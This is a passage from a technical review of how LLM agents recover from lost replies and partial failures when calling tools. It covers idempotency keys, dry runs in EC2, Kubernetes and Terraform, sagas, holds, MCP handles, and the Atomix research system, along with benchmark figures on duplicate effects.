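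Similar words can also stop an agent from retrying when it should. Retinraj gave two OpenAI models tasks that called for "exactly one" effect, such as one invoice to a client. In each case, a first attempt had never run. With the original wording, only 39 of 576 runs ended with the single effect the user wanted. Retinraj then added two sentences, one explaining that "exactly one" refers to the final effect, not the number of attempts, and one giving a recovery procedure. All 576 runs with the added sentences succeeded. In a follow-up on the same kind of case, the explanation alone was enough in 276 of 288 runs, and the procedure alone was enough in all 288.

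Li also varied the tool descriptions. Removing every statement about lagging records raised the duplicate rate from 22% to 34% on 216 matched runs. Adding a warning that a write was not idempotent left the rate about the same, at 24%, perhaps because the models already assumed this. Practical information about how long to wait before trusting a check seems to have helped.

Descriptions also affect which key a model picks. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) asked models for a single decision after a timeout. The prompt stated the service's rules and the original key, and some versions added a line with a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when that line read "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it read "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always chose correctly. A key from another operation could plausibly turn up in a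 tool's log, but the paper doesn't estimate how often that happens.

### Smaller studies

Li took the idea of paired runs from Sun (2026). In *Did It Happen?*, Sun gave agents the same timeout in both runs of a pair, but the write took effect in only one. The test used 81 templates from software engineering and five models. According to Li's summary, the models blindly repeated the write about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key, compared with 0.5% for LIMBO's frontier models. The choice of models could account for much of the gap, since GPT-4.1 duplicated 83% of LIMBO's writes on the faults that a check can resolve. Sun didn't test lagging records or half-finished batches.

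Swamy (2026) built IdempotencyBench, which also compares an agent's actions with a hidden ledger. Its reported results come from scripted agents, which are fixed programs rather than language models. Swamy argues that exactly-once behaviour comes from the system that executes the calls, not from prompting, and that keys help only if they stay the same across retries. Scripted agents show what a retry rule does but not how often a model would follow it. Li's 58 repeats with a missing or changed key provide some evidence of how models behave.

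Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a wrapper around an agent's tools. After an ambiguous error, the wrapper checks whether the call took effect and, if it didn't, repeats it at most once. They ran Google's Gemini Flash-Lite 300 times on two tasks, activating a customer's account with one welcome message and recording an invoice. At the highest fault level, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on the first task and from 76% to 20% on the second. Four of the six reductions across tasks and fault levels were statistically significant at the 5% level.

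The comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit, because Mansoor and colleagues told the baseline agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. When Li rebuilt the wrapper and compared it with agents that were free to check for themselves, exactly-once success rose only from 59% to 62% for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and did not improve for the stronger models. Mansoor and colleagues also tested a version that checked but never retried, which caused duplicates in about 20% of runs, against 28% for the full wrapper and 42% for the baseline. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from the check and that each retry is another chance of a duplicate.

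The wrapper computes its key from the agent's identity, the action, the arguments and a time window. The key therefore stays the same when the wrapper itself retries a call, but changes if the model rewords an argument or repeats the call in a later window.

*UndoBench* (2026) separated the effect of the client sending idempotency keys from that of the service enforcing them. It tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on twelve workflows. When only the client's part was in place, agents recovered from a fault in 33% of the trials that they could have completed had no fault occurred. Once the services for all twelve workflows recognised repeated requests, the figure was 97%, with no duplicates in 960 trials. Like LIMBO and IdempotencyBench, it found that a key is of little use unless the service enforces it. None of the studies contradicts Li's finding that checking the records before retrying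 is enough when the reply was lost and the records are up to date.

### Simulated services

All of these researchers built the services that their agents used. The 56% figure for late requests therefore shows that frontier models usually cause a duplicate when a request is 90 seconds late, but it does not measure how often real requests are late. Li chose the 90-second delay and the range from 40 seconds to two hours, and acknowledges that the success rates for waiting depend on that choice. The estimates are also rough because there were only twelve types of task. For most models, the 74% figure for doubled requests has a 95% interval of 57% to 86%.

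The simulated services also behave better than many real ones. Li wrote both the services and their descriptions, so an agent that read about a two-minute lag could rely on it, whereas a third party's description of a real service may be out of date. LIMBO's services also always recognised a key when the delayed original arrived, even when the delay was as long as two hours. Some real services would have discarded the key by then.

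## Dry runs and previews

A dry run checks or predicts what an operation would do without doing it. This helps before the agent sends the real call, whereas idempotency keys and status checks help afterward. If a dry run times out, the agent can simply send it again.

Providers use "dry run" for three different things. For the shop's $240 charge, a *permission check* would show whether the agent's account may charge cards. *Validation* would also check the request, for instance whether the service accepts the currency. A *computed result* would show the payment record that the charge would create, including the fee. An agent that gets "OK" from a dry run needs to know which kind the service performed.

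### Four designs

The EC2 operation that starts a rented machine has a DryRun parameter that checks permissions. According to AWS's *dryRun*, a request with this parameter always returns an error, either DryRunOperation if the caller has the required permissions or UnauthorizedOperation if not. AWS's *Error codes for the Amazon EC2 API* says DryRunOperation means the request "would have succeeded", but a permission check can't establish that. AWS's definition of the parameter doesn't mention checking whether a machine of the right type is available, so an agent shouldn't assume the dry run covers this. If an MCP server passes DryRunOperation on as a tool execution error, the model may try to repair a request that had nothing wrong with it.

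Google's *Change validation*, a design rule for its own interfaces, requires a service to run the permission checks and all other validation that a live request would face when a request sets the field validate_only to true. The dry run must fail if the service determines that the real request would fail. Otherwise the caller gets the response that the real request would have produced, without values that the service can't sensibly supply in advance, such as an automatically generated ID.

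The validate_only option is voluntary for most Google interfaces but mandatory for changes to "declarative-friendly" resources, which suit software that works from a description of the desired end state. Google's *Required change validation* describes an automatic check that reads an interface's definition and reports any such operation that lacks the field. In Google's advertising interface, however, validate_only returns only errors, so a caller learns whether a request is valid but not what it would produce.

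Kubernetes is a widely used system for running software on a cluster, which is a group of machines. Users change the cluster by asking its API server to create, update or delete stored descriptions called objects. A request with the parameter dryRun=All goes through every normal stage except storage. The API server checks authorisation, runs the admission controllers (components that can alter or reject a request), merges the change with any existing object and validates the result. It then returns the object it would have stored, with the normal status code. Under *KEP-576* (2018), the proposal for this feature, a dry run of creating an object whose name is already in use fails with the same error as the real request.

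Kubernetes treats "?dryRun" without a value as an ordinary request, so a deletion sent that way goes ahead. The command-line program kubectl also has a client mode for dry runs, which prints the object it would send without sending it, so the agent doesn't learn whether the server would accept the object.

HashiCorp's Terraform manages servers, networks and other infrastructure from a written configuration of what should exist. According to the company's *terraform plan command*, Terraform makes a plan by reading the current state of existing objects, comparing the configuration with its earlier record, and proposing changes that would make the infrastructure match the configuration. The plan covers a set of changes instead of a single request. A user can save it to a file and later pass the file to the apply command, which carries out the planned operations.

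| Design | Kind of dry run | What may differ at execution |
|---|---|---|
| EC2's DryRun | Permission check | Anything except permission, and permission too if someone changes it |
| validate_only under Google's design rule | Computed result | Generated values; anything that changes after the check |
| dryRun=All in Kubernetes | Computed result | Generated names, IDs and timestamps; assigned network addresses; fields that admission controllers set; anything that changes after the check |
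| Terraform's saved plan | Computed result for many objects | Anything that changes after the plan, unless Terraform detects it |

### How Kubernetes keeps dry runs free of side effects

Kubernetes guarantees that a dry run has no side effects, but a request may pass through code that the Kubernetes project did not write. One example is an admission webhook, an admission controller that runs as a separate service and that the API server calls over the network. Most webhooks only read the request they receive, but some also change something elsewhere. For example, a webhook might reserve a software licence in a company database whenever somebody asks to start a program. A dry run that reached this webhook would reserve a licence for a program that nobody started. The API server can't check what the webhook does, just as an MCP client can't check what a tool does.

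The webhook's author must therefore declare its behaviour in the sideEffects configuration field. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* defines the two values now in use. OKD, a community distribution of Kubernetes, also documents two older ones, Some and Unknown.

| Declared value | Meaning | What the API server does with a dry run that matches the webhook |
|---|---|---|
| None | Calling the webhook has no side effects | Calls the webhook |
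| NoneOnDryRun | The webhook may have side effects but suppresses them in a dry run | Calls the webhook with a field marking the request as a dry run |
| Some, Unknown | The webhook has side effects, or nobody has declared whether it does | Rejects the whole request without calling the webhook |

If the licence webhook declares NoneOnDryRun, it can check during a dry run whether a licence is free without reserving it, so the user learns whether the program could start. If the value is Unknown, the API server rejects the dry run with a 400 Bad Request error, because calling the webhook might cause an effect that the caller did not ask for. The user then learns nothing about the program, although a real request would still go through.

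KEP-576 proposed a simpler true-or-false field that defaulted to false. According to Kubernetes' *Deprecated API Migration Guide*, the current version of the configuration format requires the sideEffects field, with no default, and accepts only None and NoneOnDryRun. Kubernetes stopped serving the older version in release 1.22. An author whose webhook has side effects now has to make the webhook detect dry runs before registering it with an accurate declaration.

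Two cases show the older rule in practice. In September 2020, a tester reported to Red Hat that dry runs for creating a pod, the basic unit of running software in Kubernetes, always failed in a test build of its OpenShift 4.6 platform. The build had begun registering an Amazon webhook that did not support dry runs, and a build three days later fixed the problem. In the forum thread *ECK 1.4.1 dry run is not working*, a user of Elastic's search software got the same error. All nine of the software's webhooks still had the value Unknown after an upgrade, although another installation method set the correct value.

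Elastic's only problem seems to have been a missing declaration. Its users could not run a harmless preview, and a clear error message identified the webhook to complain about. An MCP provider that leaves out its annotations faces less pressure to add them, because clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

The API server requires the declaration but can't test whether it is true. A webhook that declares None and writes to a database anyway will also write during a dry run. The API server's refusal is a contract, but it depends on a hint from the webhook's author.

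Side effects can also remain after an ordinary request fails. For example, the licence webhook might reserve a licence before a later check rejects the program. Kubernetes therefore requires authors of webhooks with side effects to run a process that periodically compares their outside data with the cluster and corrects it.

### Three files to delete

A preview reflects the state of the data when the service computed it. Suppose an agent tidies a shared folder with a tool that deletes every file whose name begins with "draft-". At 10:00 the agent runs a preview, which lists draft-1, draft-2 and draft-3, and the client shows the user "3 files to delete". The user approves at 10:40. By then, one colleague has written new notes into draft-2 and another has added draft-4.

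| What the tool does at 10:40 | draft-1 and draft-3 | draft-2, edited at 10:10 | draft-4, added at 10:25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the naming rule again | Deletes them | Deletes it with the new notes | Deletes it, though the user never saw it |
| Deletes the three names from the preview | Deletes them | Deletes it with the new notes | Keeps it |
| Deletes each listed file only if it is unchanged | Deletes them | Keeps it | Keeps it |
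| Carries out the plan only if nothing in the folder has changed | Keeps them | Keeps it | Keeps it |

Comparing the count again at 10:40 would not be a reliable safeguard. If someone had moved draft-1 to another folder before the colleague added draft-4, the rule would still match three files, but not the three that the user approved.

For a cleanup, the user probably wants to delete only the unchanged files. The all-or-nothing rule is better when the changes depend on each other, such as moving a database and then deleting the old copy. Its drawback is that in a busy folder, each new preview may go stale before anyone approves it.

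### Version tags and conditional writes

A service can let a tool delete only unchanged files by giving each file a version tag, a value that changes whenever the file does. The preview includes the tags, and the agent sends them back with the deletion. The service then carries out a conditional write, deleting each file only if its tag still matches. The service has to compare the tag and delete the file in one step, because if the agent compared the tags itself and then sent an ordinary deletion, a colleague could edit the file in between.

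Kubernetes calls its tag resourceVersion. A client that replaces an object sends the resourceVersion it read earlier, and the API server returns 409 Conflict if the object has changed since. A client that changes only part of an object can also send the tag, or it can make the change conditional on one value. Kubernetes gives the example of raising a counter only if it still has the expected value.

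A conditional write would protect a shop's stock count when an agent tries to undo its change after another sale. If the agent lowered the count from 50 to 49 and the sale then lowered it again, the agent can ask the service to write 50 only if the count is still 49. The service refuses, and the agent knows that it has to work out a new value.

Version tags also prevent some duplicates. Suppose an agent updates an object at version 7, gets no reply and sends the same update again. The copy that arrives first moves the object to a new version, and the API server rejects the other, however late it arrives. The agent may get a conflict error caused by its own first attempt, so it has to read the object to see whether its change is there. A tag can't prevent a duplicate of the $240 charge, because a new charge has no earlier version.

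Conflict errors protect a colleague's work only if the agent responds by checking what changed. An agent that fetches the new tag and resends the old change will overwrite the colleague's edit anyway. If a person approved the original change, the agent should show that person the new state before trying again.

Using a separate tag for each object can also leave a task half done, because Kubernetes cannot submit changes to several objects as one transaction. Its clients send a series of requests, so the API server could accept two changes and refuse a third. The preview would not have shown that partial state.

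### Binding approval to a stored plan

Terraform's saved plan comes close to the all-or-nothing rule. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, the file fixes the changes Terraform will make, so a user can't add planning options when applying it. Terraform then doesn't prompt for confirmation, even if the plan deletes resources, because passing the file counts as approval. Without a saved plan, the apply command makes a new plan and prompts the user to approve it.

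A reply in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains how Terraform recognises an outdated plan:

1. Terraform stores its record of the infrastructure as a series of snapshots. Each has a "lineage", which identifies the series, and a "serial", a number that rises with every new snapshot.
2. A saved plan includes the lineage and serial of the snapshot behind it.
3. When a user applies the plan, Terraform fetches the latest snapshot and refuses to continue unless both values are exactly equal.

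If the plan has serial 12 and a colleague then applies another change through Terraform, the serial rises and Terraform rejects the plan. But if the colleague deletes a server on the cloud company's website, Terraform's record stays at serial 12 and the plan passes this check, which doesn't cover the live infrastructure. For runs without approval, HashiCorp recommends making sure nobody can change the infrastructure outside the Terraform workflow.

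Executing a plan can also make it stale. In the thread *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, a user's long plan failed partway, probably because of a change in Microsoft's Azure cloud interface, and Terraform would no longer display the saved plan. Making a new plan is a good way to recover from a partial state. Terraform starts from what exists and proposes only the remaining changes, so nobody has to remember which steps finished. The new plan still needs its own approval.

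Treating the plan file as approval makes sense when a person passes it to the apply command, but an agent with command-line access can create a plan and apply it a second later, before anyone has looked at it. A client can prevent this by not giving the agent access to the apply command. The client would show the user the contents of the plan file, store a fingerprint of the file with the user's approval, and apply only a file with that fingerprint. It also has to protect the file, which HashiCorp warns contains any sensitive values in readable text.

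### Previews in MCP tools

MCP has no annotation for tools that offer a preview, as Trofimov and Novikov point out. A provider can still build one, most simply by adding a dry_run argument to the tool. The same annotations then apply to both the preview and the real operation, so readOnlyHint has to be false and a cautious client asks for permission even to run the preview. The proposed tools/resolve request would help with this, but it returns annotations, not a preview of results. If the model omits the dry_run argument, the tool may carry out the real operation, which the provider can prevent by making the argument required.

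Two separate tools work better. In the folder example, preview_delete would be read-only and return the list of files with a plan number, and apply_delete would accept only that number. The server would keep the file names and version tags, so the model could not change the arguments between approval and execution. The server could also carry out each plan at most once, which would let the plan number serve as an idempotency key.

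The quality of the preview also depends on who computes it. Kubernetes puts a dry-run request through the same stages as a real one. A third party that wraps a service without a dry-run mode has to predict the result with its own code, which may not match the service's rules.

Kubernetes and Google both require the same permissions for a dry run as for the real request, so an administrator can't use permissions alone to limit an agent to previews. A server between the agent and the service could instead hold the permissions and forward only dry runs until the user approves a change.

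### What a preview can and cannot show

A preview shows the user what a call would change. If a confirmation dialog shows only the call, such as "delete files beginning with draft-", the user can't tell whether it would delete three files or three thousand. The client should show the preview as the service returned it, because a model's summary may contain mistakes. A preview also lets the agent catch many bad arguments before they do any harm.

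Trofimov and Novikov argue that an agent can check a workflow's limits before acting only if it can observe the relevant values without causing an effect. For the trip that went over budget, read-only quotes for the flight and the hotel would have let the agent see the problem before it paid for anything. Each quote on its own is within the budget, so the agent or its client still has to add them up. The prices could also rise before the booking unless the seller commits to them.

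Steps that depend on each other are harder to preview. A Kubernetes dry run stores nothing, so if an agent dry-runs creating an object and then updating it, the second dry run fails with NotFound, even though the real sequence might work. Similarly, the shop can't fully preview an order that needs a payment identifier before the payment exists. Terraform avoids part of this problem by planning a set of changes together.

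It is less clear how much agents benefit from previews. Trofimov and Novikov's 2026 study recorded the annotations of MCP tools without calling them, so it can't show whether agents use previews. Li's LIMBO experiments tested idempotency keys and status checks, not previews. Agents in those experiments nearly always used optional keys, so they might also use a well-documented preview. A stale preview could still make an agent overconfident, as Li's guard did with GPT-6 Sol. A direct test would give agents the same tasks with and without previews, change the data between preview and execution, and count the unwanted effects.

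Some actions can't be fully previewed because the important result is another person's response. Trofimov and Novikov observe that an agent negotiating for a user can't learn how the other side will react to an offer without sending it. A language model could predict the reaction, but the other side wouldn't be bound by the prediction. A dry run of an email can show the final text and expand "all staff" into 1,200 recipients, which might well prevent a mistake, but it can't show what the recipients will do.

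A preview can also succeed when the action is premature. In another of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent sends a job offer before the hiring decision is approved, and approval is then denied. A dry run would have found nothing wrong with the letter and would not have shown that the agent needed to wait for the decision.

The shop's charge raises a similar difficulty, because the customer's bank decides whether to approve the $240 only when asked. A dry run that never contacts the bank can't show what the bank would decide, but a hold can because it contacts the bank.

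## Holds, compensation and transactional endpoints

A hold on the customer's card would show whether the bank approves the $240, but the sale also needs an order and an email, each in a different system. The shop wants all three changes or none. If the changes were entries in a single database, the shop could ensure this with a transaction.

### Transactions inside one database

A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database carries out as a unit. Suppose the shop kept customer balances, orders and outgoing messages in one database. A program could open a transaction, subtract $240 from the customer's balance, add order 1042, add a message to the outgoing list, and then ask the database to commit, which makes the changes final. Databases typically offer four guarantees, known by the initials ACID:

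- Atomicity means that all three changes take effect or none do, even if the machine crashes halfway. The database writes each change to a log first, so after a restart it can finish the transactions that had committed and undo the others.
- Consistency means that the database refuses a commit that would break a declared rule, such as a ban on negative balances.
- Isolation means that, at the strictest setting, no other program sees the lower balance before the order exists.
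- Durability means that committed changes survive a crash.

The reply to a commit can still get lost, but there are then two possible states instead of eight. Neither is partial, so if order 1042 exists, the customer has paid for it.

Databases commonly use locks to provide isolation. Reactive Design Patterns' *Saga* explains that other transactions that need the same data can't proceed while a lock is held. Locks shared among several systems take a lot of work to obtain, and a network failure can make them impossible to obtain. An agent would make the wait longer, because a model can take many seconds to choose its next call and a client may then wait for a person's approval. During that time, the payment company would be keeping its records locked at the request of a shop it doesn't control.

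### Prepare and commit

Two-phase commit extends atomicity to several systems. One program, the coordinator, asks each system to promise that it can make its change before any of them makes it final. For the sale, the steps would be:

1. The coordinator asks the payment company, the order system and the mail service to prepare.
2. Each one checks its part, saves the change in its log without making it final, keeps the necessary locks, and answers yes. If it can't do its part, it answers no.
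3. If all three answers are yes, the coordinator writes "commit" in its own log. Otherwise it writes "abort".
4. The coordinator sends the decision to all three and repeats it until each has confirmed.

The worst moment for the coordinator to crash is just after all three have answered yes. The payment company can't finalize the charge, because the order system may have answered no, and it can't drop the charge, because the coordinator may already have logged a commit and told the order system. All three have to wait until the coordinator restarts and reads its log. The sale is then either completed or fully undone, but the customer's money stays frozen throughout the outage.

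The coordinator has to be an ordinary program with a durable log, because a model that loses its context could also lose the decision. The bigger obstacle is that every service must offer the prepare step. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomix* that arbitrary web interfaces, mail servers and file systems don't offer one. For example, a mail server that accepts a message sends it on.

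### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, started from a different problem, which was that a long transaction in a single database holds on to resources and delays shorter ones. They proposed splitting it into a sequence of smaller transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, which can interleave with other work. Each step that might need undoing has a compensating transaction Cᵢ. The database system then guarantees one of two histories, for some step *j* before the last:

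- T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ (everything succeeded), or
- T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁ (the first *j* steps succeeded, and the system then compensated for them in reverse order).

For the sale, T₁ charges the card and C₁ refunds it; T₂ creates the order and C₂ cancels it; and T₃ sends the email. The email needs no compensation if it goes last, because no later step can fail. If the order system rejects the order because the jacket has sold out, the coordinator runs C₁ to refund the customer.

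*Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* applies the idea to a trip whose bookings sit in several services' databases. A single database always has a record of how many steps have committed, but a coordinator that calls other companies' services may not. The worst case for the sale is therefore a timeout on the charge, followed by a decision to give up. The coordinator should issue a refund only if the charge went through, which gives the history T₁, C₁; otherwise the history should be empty. To prepare for this, it can log each step and its idempotency key before the call. After a timeout or a crash, it repeats T₁ with the same key to get the outcome, and only then refunds.

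The guarantee also assumes that every compensation eventually succeeds. If a refund stays pending because the shop's balance is too low, the saga remains unfinished and someone has to monitor it. If the order system is only down, it may be better for the coordinator to keep retrying T₂ than to refund the customer and lose the sale.

Sagas do not provide isolation. Between T₁ and C₁, the customer can see the charge, and a program that totals the day's revenue will count it.

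### Reserve, confirm or cancel

In the third design, often called try-confirm-cancel, each service offers an operation that creates a hold, one that makes it final and one that releases it. The hold also expires by itself. The times in this example are invented:

1. At 10:00 the agent authorises the $240, and the payment company sets the money aside until 10:30.
2. At 10:01 the agent reserves the jacket in the order system, also until 10:30.
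3. With both holds in place, the client saves its decision to go ahead.
4. The client confirms the payment and then the order.
5. The client sends the email, which has no provisional form.

If the agent stops before step 3, both holds lapse by 10:30 and nobody has to issue a refund. Holds suit agents because a model can lose track of a task, or a user can close the application, at any point. A lost reply also does less harm at this stage. If the agent retries and authorises the card twice, $480 of the customer's credit is unavailable until the holds expire, but the customer hasn't paid anything.

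The worst time for the client to crash is between the two confirmations in step 4. If it restarts at 10:20, it reads its saved decision, repeats both confirmations and completes the sale, provided the services treat repeated confirmations as one. If it restarts at 10:40, the hold has lapsed and another customer may have bought the jacket. In that case, the shop has taken $240 for a jacket it can't deliver and has to issue a refund after all.

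Holds differ from two-phase commit because they expire. In two-phase commit, a system that has answered yes to "prepare" may not back out alone, so the result is all or nothing but the wait has no fixed end. A service that grants an expiring hold can release it without asking anyone, which limits the wait but allows a half-confirmed sale. A client can make this less likely by starting to confirm early enough. If the holds expire at 10:30 and confirming everything could take ten minutes of retries, the client should start by 10:20 and otherwise let the holds lapse.

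| Design | Failure at the worst moment | State of the sale | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare and commit | The coordinator crashes after three yes answers | Charge, order and email all prepared, none final | Wait for the coordinator to restart |
| Saga | The charge times out and the shop gives up the sale | Customer may have paid; no order, no email | Find out the outcome, then refund if needed |
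| Reserve, confirm or cancel | The client crashes between two confirmations | Customer has paid; jacket held until 10:30; no email | Confirm before 10:30, otherwise refund |

Holds also tie up the service's inventory. Nobody else can buy the jacket while it is on hold, and an agent that compared ten hotels by holding a room in each would block nine rooms it didn't want. A later section discusses who should choose the terms.

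### Handles for unfinished work in MCP

A hold needs an identifier so that a later call can confirm or cancel it. In MCP that identifier is a handle, such as the one for an empty payment described earlier. The MCP specification lists shopping carts, open browser windows and database transactions as examples of what a handle can refer to. In its worked example, a tool called create_basket returns the handle "bsk_a1b2c3", and the model passes the handle to add_item along with a product code.

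The specification offers four pieces of advice on designing handles:

- The server should check on every call that the caller may use the handle. A server without authentication can't do this, so anyone who has the handle can use it. Such a handle should be hard to guess and have a limited lifetime.
- The handle should be opaque, because callers may try to parse or guess one with a visible structure.
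- The creation tool's description should state how long the server keeps the data, for example "baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity", so that the model can see this before creating anything.
- A call with an expired or unknown handle should return a tool execution error that explains the problem, so that the model can create a new one.

MCP comes closest to declaring how long work may stay unfinished in its advice on lifetimes, which is optional and puts the deadline in prose for the model. The protocol has no concept of a handle, so a client can't tell that "bsk_a1b2c3" names something that will expire, list the handles still open, or find the tool that releases one. As with files in the trash, the tool's result should give the exact deadline of a particular hold.

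The recommended recovery from an expired handle is to create a new one, which suits baskets better than payments. Rebuilding an expired basket takes the user a few minutes. But suppose an agent confirms a payment, gets no reply, and returns the next day to an unknown-handle error. The payment company may have taken the money before the server discarded the record, so a model that follows the advice and creates a new payment could charge the customer twice. A payment server should therefore distinguish between a hold that lapsed unconfirmed and a handle it no longer recognises.

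### The eight anomalies

All three designs depend on operations that the service has to offer. Trofimov and Novikov identify these operations by listing the ways a workflow can go wrong and what would prevent each. They record a workflow as a history that separates the effects that took place in the world from what the client observed about them ("confirmed", "failed" or "unknown"). A workflow ends when it commits or aborts, and committing also asserts that certain required operations took effect. An effect survives if it took place and nothing neutralised it. A history is safe if it contains none of the eight patterns below.

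| Family | Anomaly | Forbidden pattern | What the service must expose | Expressible in MCP's hints? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Duplicated effect | One intended operation takes effect twice | A way to recognise repeats of the same operation | In part, through idempotentHint |
| Uncertainty | Missing effect | The workflow commits without an effect it required | An authoritative outcome; joint prepare and commit for several effects | No |
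| Uncertainty | Orphaned compensation | The client compensates without knowing the outcome | A way to settle the outcome first | No |
| Workflow | Residue | The workflow aborts but an effect survives | A way to prevent the effect or safely neutralise it | No |
| Workflow | Premature effect | An effect that may not survive gets out before the workflow ends | A quote, a dry run or a hold | No |
| Workflow | Contaminated effect | A committed effect depends on one that doesn't survive | Stable identifiers for effects, and control over when dependent ones become final | No |
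| Interaction | Conflicting effects | Independent workflows change one resource, and the order matters | Coordination on the shared resource | No; openWorldHint shows only that a tool reaches outside |
| Interaction | Phantom | An outsider's reaction outlasts the effect that caused it | Control over who can see the effect, and when | No |

The uncertainty family covers the three risky responses to the $240 charge that times out. Repeating the charge risks a duplicate, continuing risks a missing payment, and refunding it unconditionally is an orphaned compensation. Trofimov and Novikov argue that the family is complete because the other responses, waiting, checking and asking a person, create no new effects. An orphaned compensation counts as a violation when the client issues it, even if the charge turns out to have gone through, because the client didn't know that at the time.

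The trip that went over its 1,500-euro budget belongs to the workflow family because the non-refundable flight stayed booked after the agent aborted the trip. If the airline had offered a hold, the agent could have added up the prices before either booking became final.

Reversible steps can also do harm. Suppose an agent explores two plans for a meeting at once. One plan reserves a room, and the other sends out invitations that name it. If the agent picks the second plan and drops the first, it releases the room, and the invitations name a room that nobody has booked. Databases have a similar fault called a dirty read, in which one transaction relies on data that another later rolls back.

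In the interaction family, two coding agents start from the same version of a shared file and publish incompatible updates without seeing each other's. The result depends on which update arrives last. If the file keeps its earlier versions, someone can undo one update and reapply it on top of the other. This method can't repair a phantom, such as the supplier's reaction to the withdrawn offer.

Whether some of these patterns count as errors depends on what the client guarantees. A premature booking is not an error if the client is designed to accept early effects and compensate for them later. Compensating afterward may be the best that an agent negotiating for a user can do.

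As the last column of the table shows, MCP's hints can't fully express any of these capabilities. The closest match, idempotentHint, doesn't include an idempotency key. MCP's tasks give a client part of the evidence it needs about outcomes, but they don't cover compensation or joint commitment. A provider can still build any of these capabilities into a tool's arguments and description, but each client then has to learn them separately for each tool.

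Trofimov and Novikov conjecture, but haven't proved, that the three families in their catalogue cover every loss of control their model can represent. They exclude planning mistakes, such as booking the wrong city, and false declarations, such as labelling an irreversible tool reversible. They also counted how often providers fill in the existing hints, which the next section covers.

### Four limits on software outside the service

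Trofimov and Novikov identify four points where no client can give a general guarantee unless the service takes part. They derive these limits from their definitions and leave formal proofs to future work.

Suppose the charge times out and the payment company offers no idempotency key, status lookup or lasting acknowledgement. The client then has no way to find out whether the charge went through. It has four ways to end the sale, and each gives the wrong result in at least one of the two cases.

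| Client's action | If the charge went through | If it never ran |
|---|---|---|
| Charges again | Customer pays twice | Correct |
| Treats the sale as paid | Correct | Goods ship unpaid |
| Refunds without checking | Customer gets the money back, by luck | Shop gives away $240 |
| Gives up without a refund | Customer has paid for nothing | Correct |

As in Li's first proposition, both worlds look the same to the client, and the way out is again in the service's hands.

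**Irreversible changes in the wrong order.** Suppose two agents manage one investment account. One tells the broker to sell all the shares, and the other tells it to buy 100. The account ends with 100 shares if the sale happens first and none if the purchase does. A database could undo both changes and redo them in the intended order, but nobody can undo a completed trade. Someone may be able to correct a particular case, such as by selling the extra 100 shares at today's price, but no correction works in general. The broker, or something else that both agents' instructions pass through, has to put the instructions in order before they are carried out.

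Compensation can't always undo how outsiders react to an action. For example, a customer might read a shop's confirmation email and cancel an order for a similar jacket at another shop. If the sale then fails, the first shop can send a correction, but it has no tool that restores the other order. Its only reliable protection is to delay the email until the sale can no longer fail.

**Several irreversible effects at different services.** The shop can protect its sale by sending the email last because only one of the three steps is irreversible. A trip with a non-refundable flight and a non-refundable hotel from different companies has two irreversible steps. If the client buys the flight and the hotel then refuses the booking, the client can neither complete the trip nor undo the flight. Booking the hotel first could instead leave the client with a room and no flight. Retrying with an idempotency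 key helps if the hotel's system is briefly down, but not if the rooms have sold out. With a prepare step, the hotel would have promised the room before the flight became final. An expiring hold gives nearly the same protection if the client confirms before it expires.

### Atomix and Cordon

Within these limits, client-side software can still do a lot if it knows how each tool behaves. Two research systems from 2026 place such software between the agent and its tools, and both depend on accurate tool descriptions.

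Atomix, the system that Mohammadi and colleagues built, requires an adapter for each tool, which is a short piece of code that tells Atomix what the tool does. The adapter supplies:

- the resources a call reads or may change, such as "order 1042"
- an idempotency key
- an effect class, which is reversible (possibly at a cost), bufferable, or irreversible
- where necessary, code for releasing or compensating the effect.

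The class determines when the call runs. In the shop's case, Atomix would run the charge and the order at once and return the real confirmations. It would hold back the email, which is irreversible, and return an acknowledgement that it is queued. When the agent finishes, Atomix "seals" the transaction so nothing more can be added. It then either commits and sends the email, or aborts, which discards the email, cancels the order and refunds the charge.

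Before committing, Atomix also checks for conflicts with other agents. Every transaction gets a number, called an epoch, and each resource *r* has a frontier, a number showing how far earlier work on that resource has finished. A transaction *T* with epoch *e*(*T*) may commit only if frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that it read or may have changed. If one agent's cancellation of order 1042 has epoch 7 and another agent's change of address has epoch 8, the second must wait for the first to finish. If the order has changed since the second transaction read it, that transaction aborts and tries again.

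Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, using GPT-4.1. They made individual tool calls fail at random and counted a task as a success only if it left no duplicates or leftover effects. When 30% of calls failed, Atomix succeeded on 17 of 30 tasks. A method that restores the agent's saved state and replays its calls succeeded on 16, and the six other methods succeeded on at most 7%. When no calls were made to fail, Atomix completed 6 of 10 tasks, so the model's own errors caused many of the remaining failures.

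The difference from replay showed up with emails. In 500 runs, the workflow aborted for one of five reasons, such as a failed tool or an outdated reading, so the email should not have gone out.

| Method | Unwanted emails in 500 runs |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Saga with compensations | 400 |
| Restore and replay | 200 |
| Try-confirm-cancel, with handlers written for the email tool | 0 |
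| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong effect class | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Atomix's design nearly guarantees its zero, since it doesn't send an email it has classed as irreversible until it commits. Try-confirm-cancel achieved the same result, but Mohammadi and colleagues estimate that it takes about 50 lines of code per tool, against 17 for an Atomix adapter. They wrote all the competing methods inside one test program, so the figures compare techniques, not finished products.

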